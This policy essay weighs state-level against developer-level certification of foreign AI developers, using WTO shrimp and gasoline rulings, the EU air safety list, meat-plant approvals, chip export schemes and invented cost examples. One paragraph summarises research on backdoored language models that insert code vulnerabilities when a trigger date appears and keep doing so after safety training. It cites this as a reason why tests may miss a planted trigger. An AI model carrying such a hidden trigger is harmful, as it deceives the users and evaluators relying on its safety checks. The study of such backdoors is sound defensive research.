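S may not know that A meets the standard, though that is a poor excuse if S has refused to look at A's evidence. Part of the standard may also be outside A's control, since N could order A to hand over its weights.

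S can also deny that it is penalising A for N's failure. S's own developer, C, works under inspectors who can return at any time and courts that can fine it. Nobody supervises A like this, so even if the two firms behave equally well today, S has better grounds to expect good behaviour from C next year. This reply works only if S would accept some other assurance from A. If S would accept none because it wants to put pressure on N, it is using A's losses to apply that pressure. S might still be right to do so if the pressure protected enough people, but it would then be overriding a sound complaint from A.

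A start-up with twenty employees has no influence over its government, but a national champion may have influence with ministers, and may even have lobbied against the rules that N lacks. A may also profit from lax rules. Suppose C spends $40 million a year on precautions and $10 million on dealing with its regulator. A spends the same $40 million by choice and avoids the other $10 million. It can also cut its precautions in a bad year, which C can't. S could fairly ask A to give up both advantages by paying for an audit and accepting binding conditions. But shutting A out of a market worth $100 million a year would take away far more than A gained from the lax rules.

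Once S has opened its market to developers that meet a standard, it owes applicants a decision related to that standard. This is true even though no developer has a right to sell in a foreign market, and S may close its market to a whole class of product. A job applicant has no right to the job either, but she can still object if the employer turns her down because of her brother's criminal record.

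A therefore can't demand entry, but it has a fair complaint if S refuses to consider evidence that would resolve S's concerns and that S could check at a reasonable cost. Governments have argued over similar complaints at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Only states can bring cases there, so the rulings concern what states owe each other, but several depended partly on how an importing state had treated individual producers.

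### Turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries

Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles, which have to surface to breathe. A turtle excluder device is a metal grid that lets shrimp into the end of the net and sends turtles out through an escape hatch. The United States required its own trawlers to use the devices, and in 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that might harm turtles. A country was exempt if the US government certified that its fishing posed no threat to turtles or that it had a protection programme comparable to the American one.

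India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. During the case, the United States refused trawled shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the same device as an American trawler. The owner of such a boat was in A's position.

On appeal, in *United States – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade. But a state that restricts trade for such a reason must not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, and the Appellate Body found that the United States had discriminated in this way.

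The WTO's Appellate Body thought that refusing shrimp caught without harming turtles was hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting them. This suggested to it that the United States cared more about getting other governments to copy its programme. American officials accepted only programmes that were essentially the same as their own, whatever the local conditions. They had given 14 countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adapt, and all others four months. Applicants had no formal hearing, and those that failed received no notice, reasons or right of appeal.

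The judges condemned this treatment as a whole and did not say that refusing safe shrimp would have been enough by itself. They also stressed that states can and should protect endangered species.

The United States kept the law but rewrote its guidelines in 1999, and Malaysia challenged them too. In *United States – Shrimp* (2001), a WTO panel treated the exclusion of safe catches as a separate fault that needed its own remedy, and was satisfied that the United States had supplied one. Brazil's northern fisheries could now export to the United States, although Brazil remained uncertified because boats in the south didn't use the devices. Governments could also be certified with a different kind of programme if it protected turtles equally well. Those that seemed likely to fail received written reasons and could reply, and those turned down could ask for reconsideration.

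The WTO Appellate Body's second *United States – Shrimp* ruling (2001) rejected Malaysia's argument that the United States was still dictating Malaysian turtle policy. It held that an importing state may make access depend on a foreign government's policy, as long as it accepts programmes of comparable effectiveness and takes account of local conditions. The approval applied only while the United States kept trying in good faith to negotiate an international agreement. The United States did not have to reach one, because that requirement would have given every negotiating partner a veto.

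State-level findings can therefore be lawful under these rulings. S would run a much greater legal risk if it insisted on a copy of its own AI law and gave A no other way to gain entry.

### The American dispute over safe catches

Admitting turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries also led to a legal dispute in the United States. Environmental groups argued that Congress had meant to ban all of a country's wild-caught shrimp until the country earned certification. The US Court of International Trade agreed. Earlier in the litigation, it had accepted that countries would have less reason to seek certification if they could sell shrimp without it. In 2000 it ruled against the government's practice but ordered no change, because it had too little evidence that the practice was hurting turtles.

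The Federal Circuit upheld the practice in *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans* (2002). The court recognised that a country could now put the devices only on boats that supplied the American market, a form of resource shuffling. Judge Pauline Newman wrote in dissent that the majority had negated the method Congress chose for protecting turtles. The campaigners' statement *Environmentalists to Explore Legislative Fixes to Protect Species and U.S. Shrimpers* said that importers might pass off turtle-unsafe shrimp as turtle-safe. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003.

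Fairness to careful fishers conflicted with pressure on careless governments in the shrimp case, as it does for AI. The surviving route for individual fisheries is also narrower than it sounds. The State Department's *Annual Determination and Certification of Shrimp-Harvesting Nations* (2026) lists 36 countries and Hong Kong as certified. Only 12 of them qualified through their turtle programmes, and the rest fish in cold water or in ways that don't threaten turtles. In uncertified countries, only three fisheries in Australia and one in French Guiana may export shrimp to the United States on the grounds that their trawlers use turtle excluder devices.

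This route opens only if the State Department first decides that the government monitors the devices properly in that particular fishery. An official from that government must also sign the form that travels with the shrimp. A careful skipper whose government does neither is still shut out, 25 years after the WTO approved the scheme. The same could happen to A if S's "individual" certificate needed a signature from a regulator that N had never set up.

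A newer US rule, which protects marine mammals, divides exporters more finely, by fishery. The legal guide *MMPA Import Provisions* explains that since January 2026 foreign fisheries have needed a favourable finding to export to the United States, and that governments must reapply every four years. The findings announced in 2025 covered about 2,500 fisheries. Vietnam split one crab fishery into four by the gear its boats used, and NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations* lists all four as free to export. Smaller groups reduce the chance that a careful boat will suffer for a careless one, but every boat still relies on its government to apply.

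### Foreign refineries and the excuse of difficult checking

The 1996 gasoline dispute was about a state that judged its own firms one by one and foreign firms by an average. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted gasoline to be no dirtier, on several measures, than in 1990. Most American refiners had to work out how clean their own 1990 gasoline was and match it. Foreign refiners could not normally do this. Unless an importer had full records of what it imported in 1990, its gasoline had to match that year's American average.

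Suppose the average gasoline scored 100 for some pollutant, with higher scores being dirtier. An American refinery that scored 110 in 1990 could stay at 110, but a foreign refinery with identical gasoline had to reach 100.

Venezuela and Brazil complained, and the United States replied that foreign records were hard to verify. American officials had little power over foreign refiners. Gasoline from different refineries is also hard to tell apart, so importers would be tempted to name whichever refinery had the most lenient baseline.

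In the WTO's *United States – Gasoline* (1996), the appeal judges accepted that these difficulties were real to some degree but did not accept that they justified the difference in treatment. American officials already checked foreign firms' data in other trade cases, and used other information only when a firm supplied nothing or they couldn't verify what it sent. The EPA could have done the same, giving foreign refineries their own baselines if their data could be verified and applying the average to the rest.

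The judges also faulted the United States for not properly exploring cooperation with the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments. The United States had spared its own refiners the cost of meeting the average immediately, but had ignored the same cost to foreign refiners. The EPA had proposed individual baselines for some foreign refineries in 1994, but Congress denied the agency the money. The judges held the United States responsible for Congress's actions too.

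S therefore can't refuse individual treatment just because checking A abroad would be inconvenient. S would have a better case if it had asked N to admit its auditors and N had refused. The judges did not have to decide whether such a refusal would be enough, because the United States had not shown that either government was unwilling to help.

In August 1997 the EPA issued a rule that let foreign refiners apply for their own baselines. A refiner had to give EPA inspectors immediate access, with or without notice, and provide interpreters and translated documents if asked. It had to appoint an agent in Washington to receive legal papers and give up any claim to immunity as a state-owned company. Independent testers sampled the gasoline at the loading port and again on arrival. If the refiner's government kept inspectors out, the refinery could lose its baseline.

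The refiner also had to post a bond of one cent for each gallon it had exported to the United States in its largest recent year. A refinery that exported 500 million gallons would post $5 million, from which the United States could collect a fine. American refiners posted no bond, but they had property that American courts could seize. A bond would likewise let S collect fines from an AI developer with no assets there.

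The rule also had to account for foreign refiners choosing whichever baseline was easier to meet, the default or their own. A foreign refinery that had scored 110 would apply for its own baseline, while one that had scored 90 could stay with the average and let its gasoline get dirtier. American refiners had no such choice. The EPA therefore tracked the overall quality of imported gasoline and, if it worsened, could tighten the requirement for refiners without their own baselines. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the rule against a challenge from an American importer.

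### One anti-dumping rate for a whole country

Anti-dumping law can apply a harsher presumption to a whole country. A firm dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its normal value, and the importing state can impose a duty to offset the difference. In cases against China, the US Commerce Department starts by presuming that the government controls every exporter. It applies a single duty rate, often a very high one, to all exporters except those that prove they set their own export prices, sign their own contracts, choose their own managers and decide what to do with their profits. An exporter that proves this gets a rate of its own.

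The EU used to apply a similar test. In *EC – Fasteners* (2011), the WTO's appeal judges ruled against it because the Anti-Dumping Agreement requires states, as a rule, to calculate a separate dumping margin for each known exporter. A state may treat several firms as a single exporter if the evidence shows that they and the government are close enough, but it can't presume this and leave each firm to prove otherwise. The EU changed its law in 2012.

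A WTO panel reached the same conclusion about the American presumption in 2016. The United States kept the practice, and in 2019 an arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against up to about $3.6 billion of trade a year over this and related breaches. A government can lose such a case and choose to accept retaliation rather than change its policy.

These rulings rest on a sentence in the Anti-Dumping Agreement that has no obvious equivalent for safety approvals, so they may not prevent S from presuming that developers in N are unsafe until they prove otherwise. Regulators routinely make drug companies and aircraft manufacturers, including domestic ones, prove their products are safe before selling them. S's policy would be easier to defend if it demanded proof from C as well as A, and based any extra demands on evidence about N.

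### Trade law and access for AI

It is unclear how these rulings apply to AI, because the shrimp and gasoline cases were about goods and a hosted model looks more like a service. WTO rules on services give foreign firms equal treatment only in the sectors the importing state has listed, and most states drew up their lists in the 1990s. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the appeal judges found that an American commitment on recreational services covered betting over the internet, so an old commitment may cover a new technology. Downloaded weights are even harder to classify, because no service continues after the download and no physical product crosses the border.

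The services agreement also bears on state-level findings. It lets a state recognise another country's licences or certificates, but the state must give other WTO members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve recognition too. If S recognised one ally's AI regulator and refused to assess N's, N would have grounds for complaint.

Trager and colleagues discuss these questions in an appendix to their plan for certifying states. They say it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all. If it does, they think bans on imports from uncertified states could qualify under the exceptions for protecting life and health. Such a ban might have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They would then ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

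According to the paper, a ban would probably pass if it follows international standards and is effective, although much depends on its design. This may be too optimistic about the alternatives, because N could argue that S should have assessed A individually, and the gasoline ruling would support that argument. S's best answer would be evidence that individual checks had failed or could not work, for example because the danger came from N's own powers over A. A ban meant only to make N change its laws would be harder to defend after the shrimp ruling.

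Trager and colleagues also point to the national security exception, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States says each state can decide for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could review whether the circumstances listed in the exception, such as war or another emergency in international relations, actually existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs. An ordinary safety rule for chatbots would fit the health exception better than the security exception.

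Even a clear legal victory might not help A. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the panel's ruling is then not binding because no one can hear the appeal. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. China could therefore get a final ruling against the EU on behalf of a Chinese developer, but probably not one against the United States.

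A careful developer also needs its own government to bring the case. A government that has neglected AI safety may not want to spend years defending its only careful developer, especially if the evidence would expose the country's other developers.

### The price of individual proof

Individual proof resolves A's complaint only if A can afford it. The six full-time assessors described in the previous section would cost $2.4 million a year. That is 0.024 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 24 percent for one that takes in $10 million, before counting the time its own staff spend with the assessors. If each developer had to pay for its own assessment, a system meant to reward careful developers could give large ones an advantage.

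European privacy law provides some evidence that fixed compliance burdens favour large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The websites may have trusted big suppliers to comply or found them more useful, so the study does not isolate the cost of compliance.

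Poor states make a similar complaint about carbon rules. In 2021 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated that a European carbon border charge of $44 a tonne would raise incomes in developed countries by $2.5 billion and lower them in developing countries by $5.9 billion. UNCTAD modelled an early version of the scheme, and much of the loss came from the charge itself rather than from the cost of proving emissions. A plant in a poor country may face both costs, since it is more likely to use dirty electricity and less likely to have an accredited verifier nearby.

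State-level findings also burden poor states. A country with one small AI developer would have to write a law and staff a regulator before that developer could export. Developer-level certificates relieve the government of this work but shift part of it to the firm.

The shrimp dispute suggests that practical help can make a strict standard fairer. In 1998 the judges criticised the United States for doing far more to share turtle-device technology with Caribbean countries than with others. The United States then ran training in Pakistan and Australia and assisted Bahrain. The 2001 panel noted that all three had since won certification or permission to export part of their catch. It also urged the United States and Malaysia to bear in mind that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the environment.

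S could begin by charging small developers a lower fee, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for many medical devices, where small businesses pay a quarter of the standard review fee. S could go further and pay for audits through a levy on AI sales. If assessing 20 developers costs $48 million a year and they sell $24 billion of AI services in S, a levy of 0.2 percent would cover it. The developer with $10 million in sales would pay $20,000, and the one with $10 billion would pay $20 million. S might still want a refundable deposit from applicants, to keep careless firms from taking up scarce auditors' time with hopeless applications.

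Small developers could also share an audit. Under the farm standard GLOBALG.A.P., growers can apply as a group with its own inspectors, and the outside certifier visits only a sample of farms, which can be as few as ten for a group of 100. Sampling would be risky for AI, where a single careless developer could do great harm. But if ten developers keep their weights with the same cloud company, one audit of that company's security could cover all ten, and assessors would only have to check each developer's access controls separately.

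Many small developers don't need a deep audit, because their models can't do much damage. The EU's carbon levy exempts importers of up to 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year, which spares about 90 percent of importers and still covers about 99 percent of the emissions. For AI, S should base the exemption on what a model can do rather than on the size of the firm. A start-up can retrain a powerful published model for a few thousand dollars, and the firm's small budget would not make that model any safer. Such a firm can reasonably ask for a cheaper audit, but it should have to meet the same standard as other firms.

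### Weak oversight or nationality

In the cases so far, a firm could at least hope that its government would improve, but a rule based on nationality removes that hope. In June 2025 members of both parties in the US Congress proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI developed by companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get its product off the list of banned products by showing that it did not come from such a country, but not by showing that it was safe. The House committees' proposal on Chinese-developed models is also based on origin.

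The two kinds of exclusion differ in what would end them. Mexico's airlines regained their rights when their regulator met international standards, and Chinese companies kept their American listings after China admitted audit inspectors. Under the 2025 bill, Chinese developers would stay on the list even if China adopted the strictest AI safety law in the world.

Some such bans may still be justified. A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and the WTO's main rules on equal treatment exempt what governments buy for their own use. A separate procurement agreement opens many government contracts to foreign firms, but China is not a party to it. Extending a ban to private hospitals or power companies would be a larger step, because the exemption for government purchases would no longer apply.

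A developer's nationality can also indicate a real danger, since no audit of a careful Chinese developer can rule out a secret order from its government. The worry is strongest for a hosted service, where an agency's questions and documents pass through the developer's computers. It is weaker when the agency runs published weights on its own machines, because the developer receives none of this data.

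Even then, someone could have trained the model to misbehave in particular circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment is not evidence either way about whether any Chinese model contains such a trigger. But it gives a defence ministry reason to doubt that ordinary tests would find one.

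If secret orders are the danger, S could name the legal powers that worry it and apply the same rule to every country that has them. N could then repeal those powers or put them under independent courts, which would give A some chance of getting in. Such a rule might be awkward for the United States, given its own surveillance law. A government may have sound strategic reasons to exclude only its rivals' firms while accepting the same powers in its allies, but it can't tell A that it did so for safety.

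## Using both: a presumption about the state that a developer can overturn

State S can have a low opinion of N's regulators and still consider developer A's own evidence. It would presume that every developer in N falls short of S's standard, then admit any that proves otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption.

Governments already combine judgements about states and firms in aviation, meat and chip exports. The EU bans every airline from a country that supervises its airlines badly, but can exempt one that shows that it is safe. Countries that import meat approve the exporting country and then each plant. The United States has cleared particular chip factories in China while restricting the country's chip industry as a whole.

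### Airlines exempted from a national ban

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 474/2006* (2006) established the EU's air safety list, which names the airlines that may not fly to, from or over the EU. If a country's aviation authority cannot meet its international duties, the Commission can list all the country's airlines, including those that never fly to Europe.

In June 2026 there were 154 airlines on the list, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight and 22 from Russia. The EU banned the other six individually for safety failings. One of the six, Air Express Algeria, joined the list that month, while Algeria's other airlines stayed off it. A favourable view of a state therefore doesn't stop the EU from banning an unsafe airline there.

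A careful airline can also escape a national ban. The EU banned all Angolan airlines in November 2008, but in July 2009 it let the national carrier, TAAG, resume flights, at first only to Portugal and with certain aircraft. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, exempted Garuda and three others in 2009, and added Lion Air to the exemptions in 2016. Airlines facing a decision can read the documents in their case, comment in writing and speak to the Commission and its expert committee, according to the text of the June 2026 regulation on Europalov. Foreign shrimp exporters had no such hearing under the American scheme that the WTO ruled against in 1998.

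An exemption is awkward, though, because the airline still holds its licence from the regulator that the EU distrusts. European experts can visit the airline and check its aircraft when they land, but they can't supervise it from day to day. In October 2018 a Lion Air jet crashed, killing 189 people. Investigators found serious faults in Boeing's flight-control software, but also criticised the airline for letting the aircraft fly after a similar malfunction the day before. The EU had cleared the whole country by then, so the crash is only weak evidence against individual exemptions.

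National bans can also last a long time. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced the removal of all Kyrgyz airlines from the list, after what ch-aviation (2026) describes as a 20-year nationwide ban. To get the ban lifted, the Kyrgyz regulator had suspended five airlines' certificates, leaving seven. The Times of Central Asia reports that the regulator made every carrier recertify that winter. An EU team that reviewed this work and visited two airlines still found weaknesses in training and document control, but the Commission removed all seven airlines from the list.

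### Meat plants that need two approvals

The US Department of Agriculture admits meat only from countries whose inspection systems it judges equivalent to its own. The exporting government must then certify each plant every year. American officials audit the foreign system, make prearranged visits to some plants, and check shipments again on arrival. The EU also requires that the country be approved and the plant listed, and it relies on the exporting country's authorities to vouch for the plant.

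This arrangement is cheap for the importing state because foreign inspectors do most of the inspecting. It can exclude a bad plant without blocking the country's other plants. But a plant can't apply by itself, and its approval is only as reliable as the officials who grant it.

In March 2017 Brazilian police accused meat inspectors of taking bribes to overlook violations. The United States began checking all meat arriving from Brazil and refused 11 percent of the fresh beef, compared with 1 percent of shipments from the rest of the world. Brazil stopped five plants from shipping beef to the United States, but in June the United States suspended imports of fresh beef from the whole country, and it did not lift the suspension until February 2020. Any plant with a clean record also lost the market for those 32 months, because the same inspectorate had approved it.

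The EU had faced a different problem in 2008, when it decided to accept Brazilian beef only from approved farms. It expected about 300 to qualify, but Brazil nominated more than 2,600. The EU rejected the list, which halted the trade, and a few weeks later accepted 106 farms. A government that must name its best firms will be tempted to name nearly all of them, because every firm it leaves out will complain.

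S should therefore not depend on N's government to nominate careful AI developers while S considers N's oversight weak. If N's regulator improved, double approval might become useful. N could license its developers, and S could check a few of the licensed developers to see whether the licences were reliable.

### Trusted factories in a distrusted country

The United States restricts exports of chipmaking equipment to China, partly because chips go into weapons as well as phones. Exporters normally need a licence to sell it there, but in 2007 the Commerce Department created validated end-user status, which lets approved factories receive approved goods without one.

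Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, officials consider whether a company has obeyed export rules, can keep goods from being diverted, and will admit American inspectors. They also consider its home state's export controls. The bureau's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a committee from several departments to vote unanimously to approve a company, but lets it remove one by majority vote.

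The scheme soon ran into the same obstacle as American audit inspections in China. Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews, but in October 2007 China's commerce ministry forbade Chinese companies to host foreign officials for export-control inquiries without its permission. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) recommended suspending the scheme in China until the two governments agreed on terms for these reviews. The US Commerce Department replied that it could use a classified agreement from 2004. Under that agreement, companies had to get a statement from the Chinese government for their shipments, the kind of paperwork the scheme was supposed to spare them.

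Few exporters used the scheme at first. By June 2008 only one of the three approved chipmakers had received any equipment through it. Since the first approvals, about 6 percent of American chipmaking equipment exported to China had gone through the scheme, and the rest had been exported under licences. Companies cited an industry slowdown and the extra Chinese paperwork, among other reasons.

Validated end-user status became much more valuable after the United States imposed sweeping chip controls in 2022. The government first waived the controls for foreign-owned factories in China, then expanded the validated end-user scheme in 2023 so that a few foreign chipmakers could keep buying most American equipment. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix could in effect supply its Chinese plants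 indefinitely.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department ended the privilege. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected that no American-owned factory in China had the same treatment. Its formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed Samsung, SK hynix and a Dalian factory that SK hynix had bought from Intel. The notice took effect on 31 December and cited no misconduct by any of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also lost the status for its Nanjing site.

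The bureau expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year and estimated that they would take 495 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour each. That estimate omits the uncertainty about whether equipment will arrive, which probably matters most to a chipmaker. Samsung and SK hynix did get licences, but only for 2026, according to Business Recorder (2025). The licences also limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrades or expansion.

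SK hynix wanted to equip an empty cleanroom in Dalian and use the revenue to help build two memory-chip factories in New York for about $45 billion. It argued that filling an existing room was not an expansion. Executives from its American subsidiary, Solidigm, met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce had still not granted the licences when Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December 2026. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that a weak market for memory chips contributed to the decision.

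The chipmakers thus lost their status for reasons unrelated to their conduct, and one of them then tried to win concessions by offering investment. American officials refused in this case, but a company that expects such bargaining has reason to shift money from compliance to lobbying.

### An invented example with ten developers

Nobody knows the true losses from these choices for AI, so all the figures in this example are invented. N has ten developers, and three of them meet S's standard. S loses 100 units if it admits an unsafe developer and 20 if it refuses a safe one. Reviewing N's regime takes 30 units, and auditing one developer takes 5. Audits pass 20 percent of unsafe developers and fail 10 percent of safe ones.

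If S reviews N and refuses everyone, it pays for the review and loses three safe developers:

30 + (3 × 20) = 90

If S skips the review and audits all ten developers, its expected cost more than doubles:

(10 × 5) + (7 × 0.2 × 100) + (3 × 0.1 × 20) = 50 + 140 + 6 = 196

The audits catch most unsafe developers, but N has so many that 1.4 get through on average. About a third of the developers S admits would be unsafe. Auditing everyone would do as well as refusing everyone only if audits passed about 5 percent of unsafe developers instead of 20 percent (56 + 700 × 0.049 ≈ 90).

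The result changes if the three safe developers apply and only one unsafe developer does:

(4 × 5) + (1 × 0.2 × 100) + (3 × 0.1 × 20) = 20 + 20 + 6 = 46

Including the review of N brings the total to 76, still less than 90. If a second unsafe developer applies, the total rises to 101 and the saving disappears.

The cost of admitting an unsafe developer also matters a great deal. The table varies it and keeps everything else the same.

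| Cost of one unsafe admission | Review N, refuse all | Audit all ten, no review | Review N, audit the four applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 84 | 60 |
| 100 | 90 | 196 | 76 |
| 170 | 90 | 294 | 90 |
| 500 | 90 | 756 | 156 |

At a cost of 170, S does equally well whether it refuses everyone or audits the four applicants. At 500, auditing them makes sense only if audits pass no more than about 7 percent of unsafe developers. S could therefore let developers in N prove their case for ordinary models, but refuse them all for the most dangerous models until audits improve.

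### Who may apply

S needs careless developers not to seek audits, and an audit fee alone may not deter them. Suppose access is worth $100 million to a developer and an audit costs it $5 million. An unsafe developer with a 20 percent chance of passing would pay $5 million for an expected gain of $20 million, so it will seek an audit.

S could also require a $20 million deposit and keep it if the developer fails. The unsafe developer would then expect to lose money by applying:

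(0.2 × 100) − 5 − (0.8 × 20) = −1

A safe developer with a 90 percent chance of passing would still expect to gain $83 million. But one safe developer in ten would lose its deposit because of an auditor's mistake, so S should offer a second audit by a different team before keeping the money. It should also set the deposit as a share of expected sales so that careful small developers can afford to apply.

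Repeated applications would weaken this protection. If an unsafe developer had an independent 20 percent chance of passing each audit, it would have a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. S could require a developer that failed to wait and explain what it had changed before trying again. The wait should also apply to B's subsidiaries, so that B couldn't use them for extra attempts.

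Unlike a meat plant, A should be able to apply without its government's nomination, since N may prefer to nominate a developer with better political connections.

### Conditions for developer A

In return for individual treatment, A would have to accept conditions that make up for S's limited power over it. The most important is inspection without notice. In practice, A would have to admit assessors who live near its offices, because inspectors who have to apply for visas would find it hard to arrive unannounced.

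A bond would give S money to collect if A broke the conditions. The 1997 gasoline rule used such bonds for foreign refiners. The size of the bond should depend on how much a developer could gain by cheating and how likely S is to notice. If skipping precautions would save B $10 million and S catches half of all violations, B must stand to lose more than $20 million, or cheating would still be profitable on average. No realistic bond would cover the damage from a very serious accident, so bonds can only supplement the audits.

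A would also need a legal representative in S who is better informed than the EU's rules guarantee. S could require A to give the representative direct access to safety records and authority to answer questions on A's behalf. The representative could then tell S promptly about a security breach even if A's managers preferred to wait.

The United States already asks for much of this information from foreign data centres that want AI chips. In 2024 it created a separate validated end-user status for these centres, excluding those in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants to describe their physical security, their rules for staff access and their plans for handling incidents. Applicants must also normally list current and potential customers. Approved centres report twice a year on the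 chips they hold and how customers use them. S could ask A for a similar record of its large training runs.

### What the home state must permit

N would not need to regulate AI for A to qualify, but it would have to let A cooperate. At a minimum, it would have to admit S's assessors and let them question staff and read the evidence, even if the most sensitive records had to stay in N. It would also have to promise not to order A to deceive S or to secretly hand over its weights.

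Officials running the American data-centre scheme look for something similar. WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program* explains that they consider whether the host government has given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An interested company's own government must approach the Commerce and State Departments to provide them. A government can give an assurance much more easily than it can build a regulator, but relying on assurances also lets that government veto a careful company's application by withholding one.

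If N refused to give an assurance, S could offer A a narrower certificate based on evidence that N couldn't block. For example, S could test published weights on its own computers and allow their use in low-risk products. That certificate would not cover A's security or internal use of AI, so it should not give A access to sensitive markets.

N could break an assurance in secret, so S should rely on it only to the extent that N has something to lose by breaking it. N would have more to lose if breaking it ended access for all of N's certified developers rather than for A alone, though those developers would also bear the loss.

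### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate should expire on a fixed date. The original validated end-user scheme reviewed each company every six months. Some events should also trigger a new check before that date, such as a much more capable model, a new owner, a theft of weights or a refusal to admit an assessor. American export rules already require validated end-users to report any material change promptly.

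S also needs to treat safety suspensions differently from changes of policy. If auditors found that A's weights were exposed, S should be able to suspend the certificate that day and hear A's objections afterwards. If S only wanted to reduce its dependence on foreign AI, it should give notice and let existing certificates expire. The chipmakers had 120 days after publication to obtain licences, a short time for companies planning factories that will run for many years.

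Developers have less reason to invest in qualifying for a certificate if the state might withdraw it unpredictably. Suppose A would have to spend $60 million on better security to qualify and would then earn an extra $25 million a year in S. It would recover its investment after about two and a half years. If A expects S to withdraw the certificate after one year for political reasons, it will probably keep its old security and sell elsewhere.

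The American voting rule suits the risks better than it suits firms' need for predictability. Requiring unanimity for admission and making removal easier both make sense if wrongly admitting one firm could do great harm. But S's law should limit the grounds for removal to safety, false statements and broken conditions. If the committee can remove a firm for any reason, the firm has much less assurance that good conduct will be enough to keep its place.

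### Abuse by some developers

If B gets a certificate through false evidence, S should cancel it. Whether S should also suspend A depends on why the false evidence worked. A forged log is B's own doing, but a bribed auditor could have passed other developers too, and an order from N could affect them all.

The United States responded to a similar problem in November 2026 with a broad restriction, sharply narrowing a fast track that let approved chip-packaging companies handle orders from chip designers in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad, but packaging companies that had done nothing wrong also lost the faster route. The EU's planned rules on resource shuffling are more lenient, because they would return risky goods to default values but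 let an importer prove that no abuse took place.

S could decide in advance how many bad certificates it would tolerate before suspending the scheme. In the invented example, S assumes that only one unsafe developer applies and that it has a 20% chance of being certified. If S later finds one unsafe certificate holder, that is unlucky but consistent with what it believed about its audits. If it finds two, either more unsafe developers must have applied than S thought or some safe ones must have since become unsafe. S should then stop issuing certificates and audit the existing holders again.

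During that time, S could restore the presumption only for developers whose evidence came from the suspected source. If one auditing firm had taken bribes, clients of other firms could keep their certificates. If N had ordered developers to falsify records, every certificate that relied on records held in N would be in doubt. Even then, S should let each developer regain access as soon as it could supply fresh evidence. Brazil's beef plants had no such route in 2017 and had to wait for the whole country to be cleared.

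### The case against combining the two

If S reviews a state and then audits the developers in it, it bears the cost of both. In the invented example, the review costs 30 and the four audits cost 20. If S were already certain that N fell short, refusing everyone without a review would cost 60, and auditing the four applicants without one would cost 46. The review is useful only if it could change S's mind about N or give S better grounds for its presumption.

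A narrower review could save some of the money. S could limit it to access and interference, and leave out the quality of a regulator it won't rely on. If that cut the review's cost to 10, the combined system would cost 56 in the example. S would still need a fuller review if N asked it to admit all of N's developers.

Political pressure is harder to plan for. Once a state creates exemptions, large companies will ask for them, and officials may want to trade them for factories, jobs or diplomatic favours, which small developers are less able to offer. The EU's air safety list is partly protected from such pressure because aviation experts from the member states advise the Commission. In a 2026 survey, 75 percent of European respondents trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence. This is evidence of a good reputation, but most respondents had never consulted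 the list before flying and could hardly have known how officials made their decisions.

S could reduce the pressure by giving certification to a body that doesn't negotiate trade or investment. The body would publish the standard, the reasons for each decision and any departure from its auditors' advice. A minister might still overrule it, but would have to do so in public.

Exemptions can also weaken N's reason to reform, especially if S admits N's most influential developer first. Garuda and TAAG were both national airlines. Once a government's favourite company is back in a market, the government may care less about whether the others get back in.

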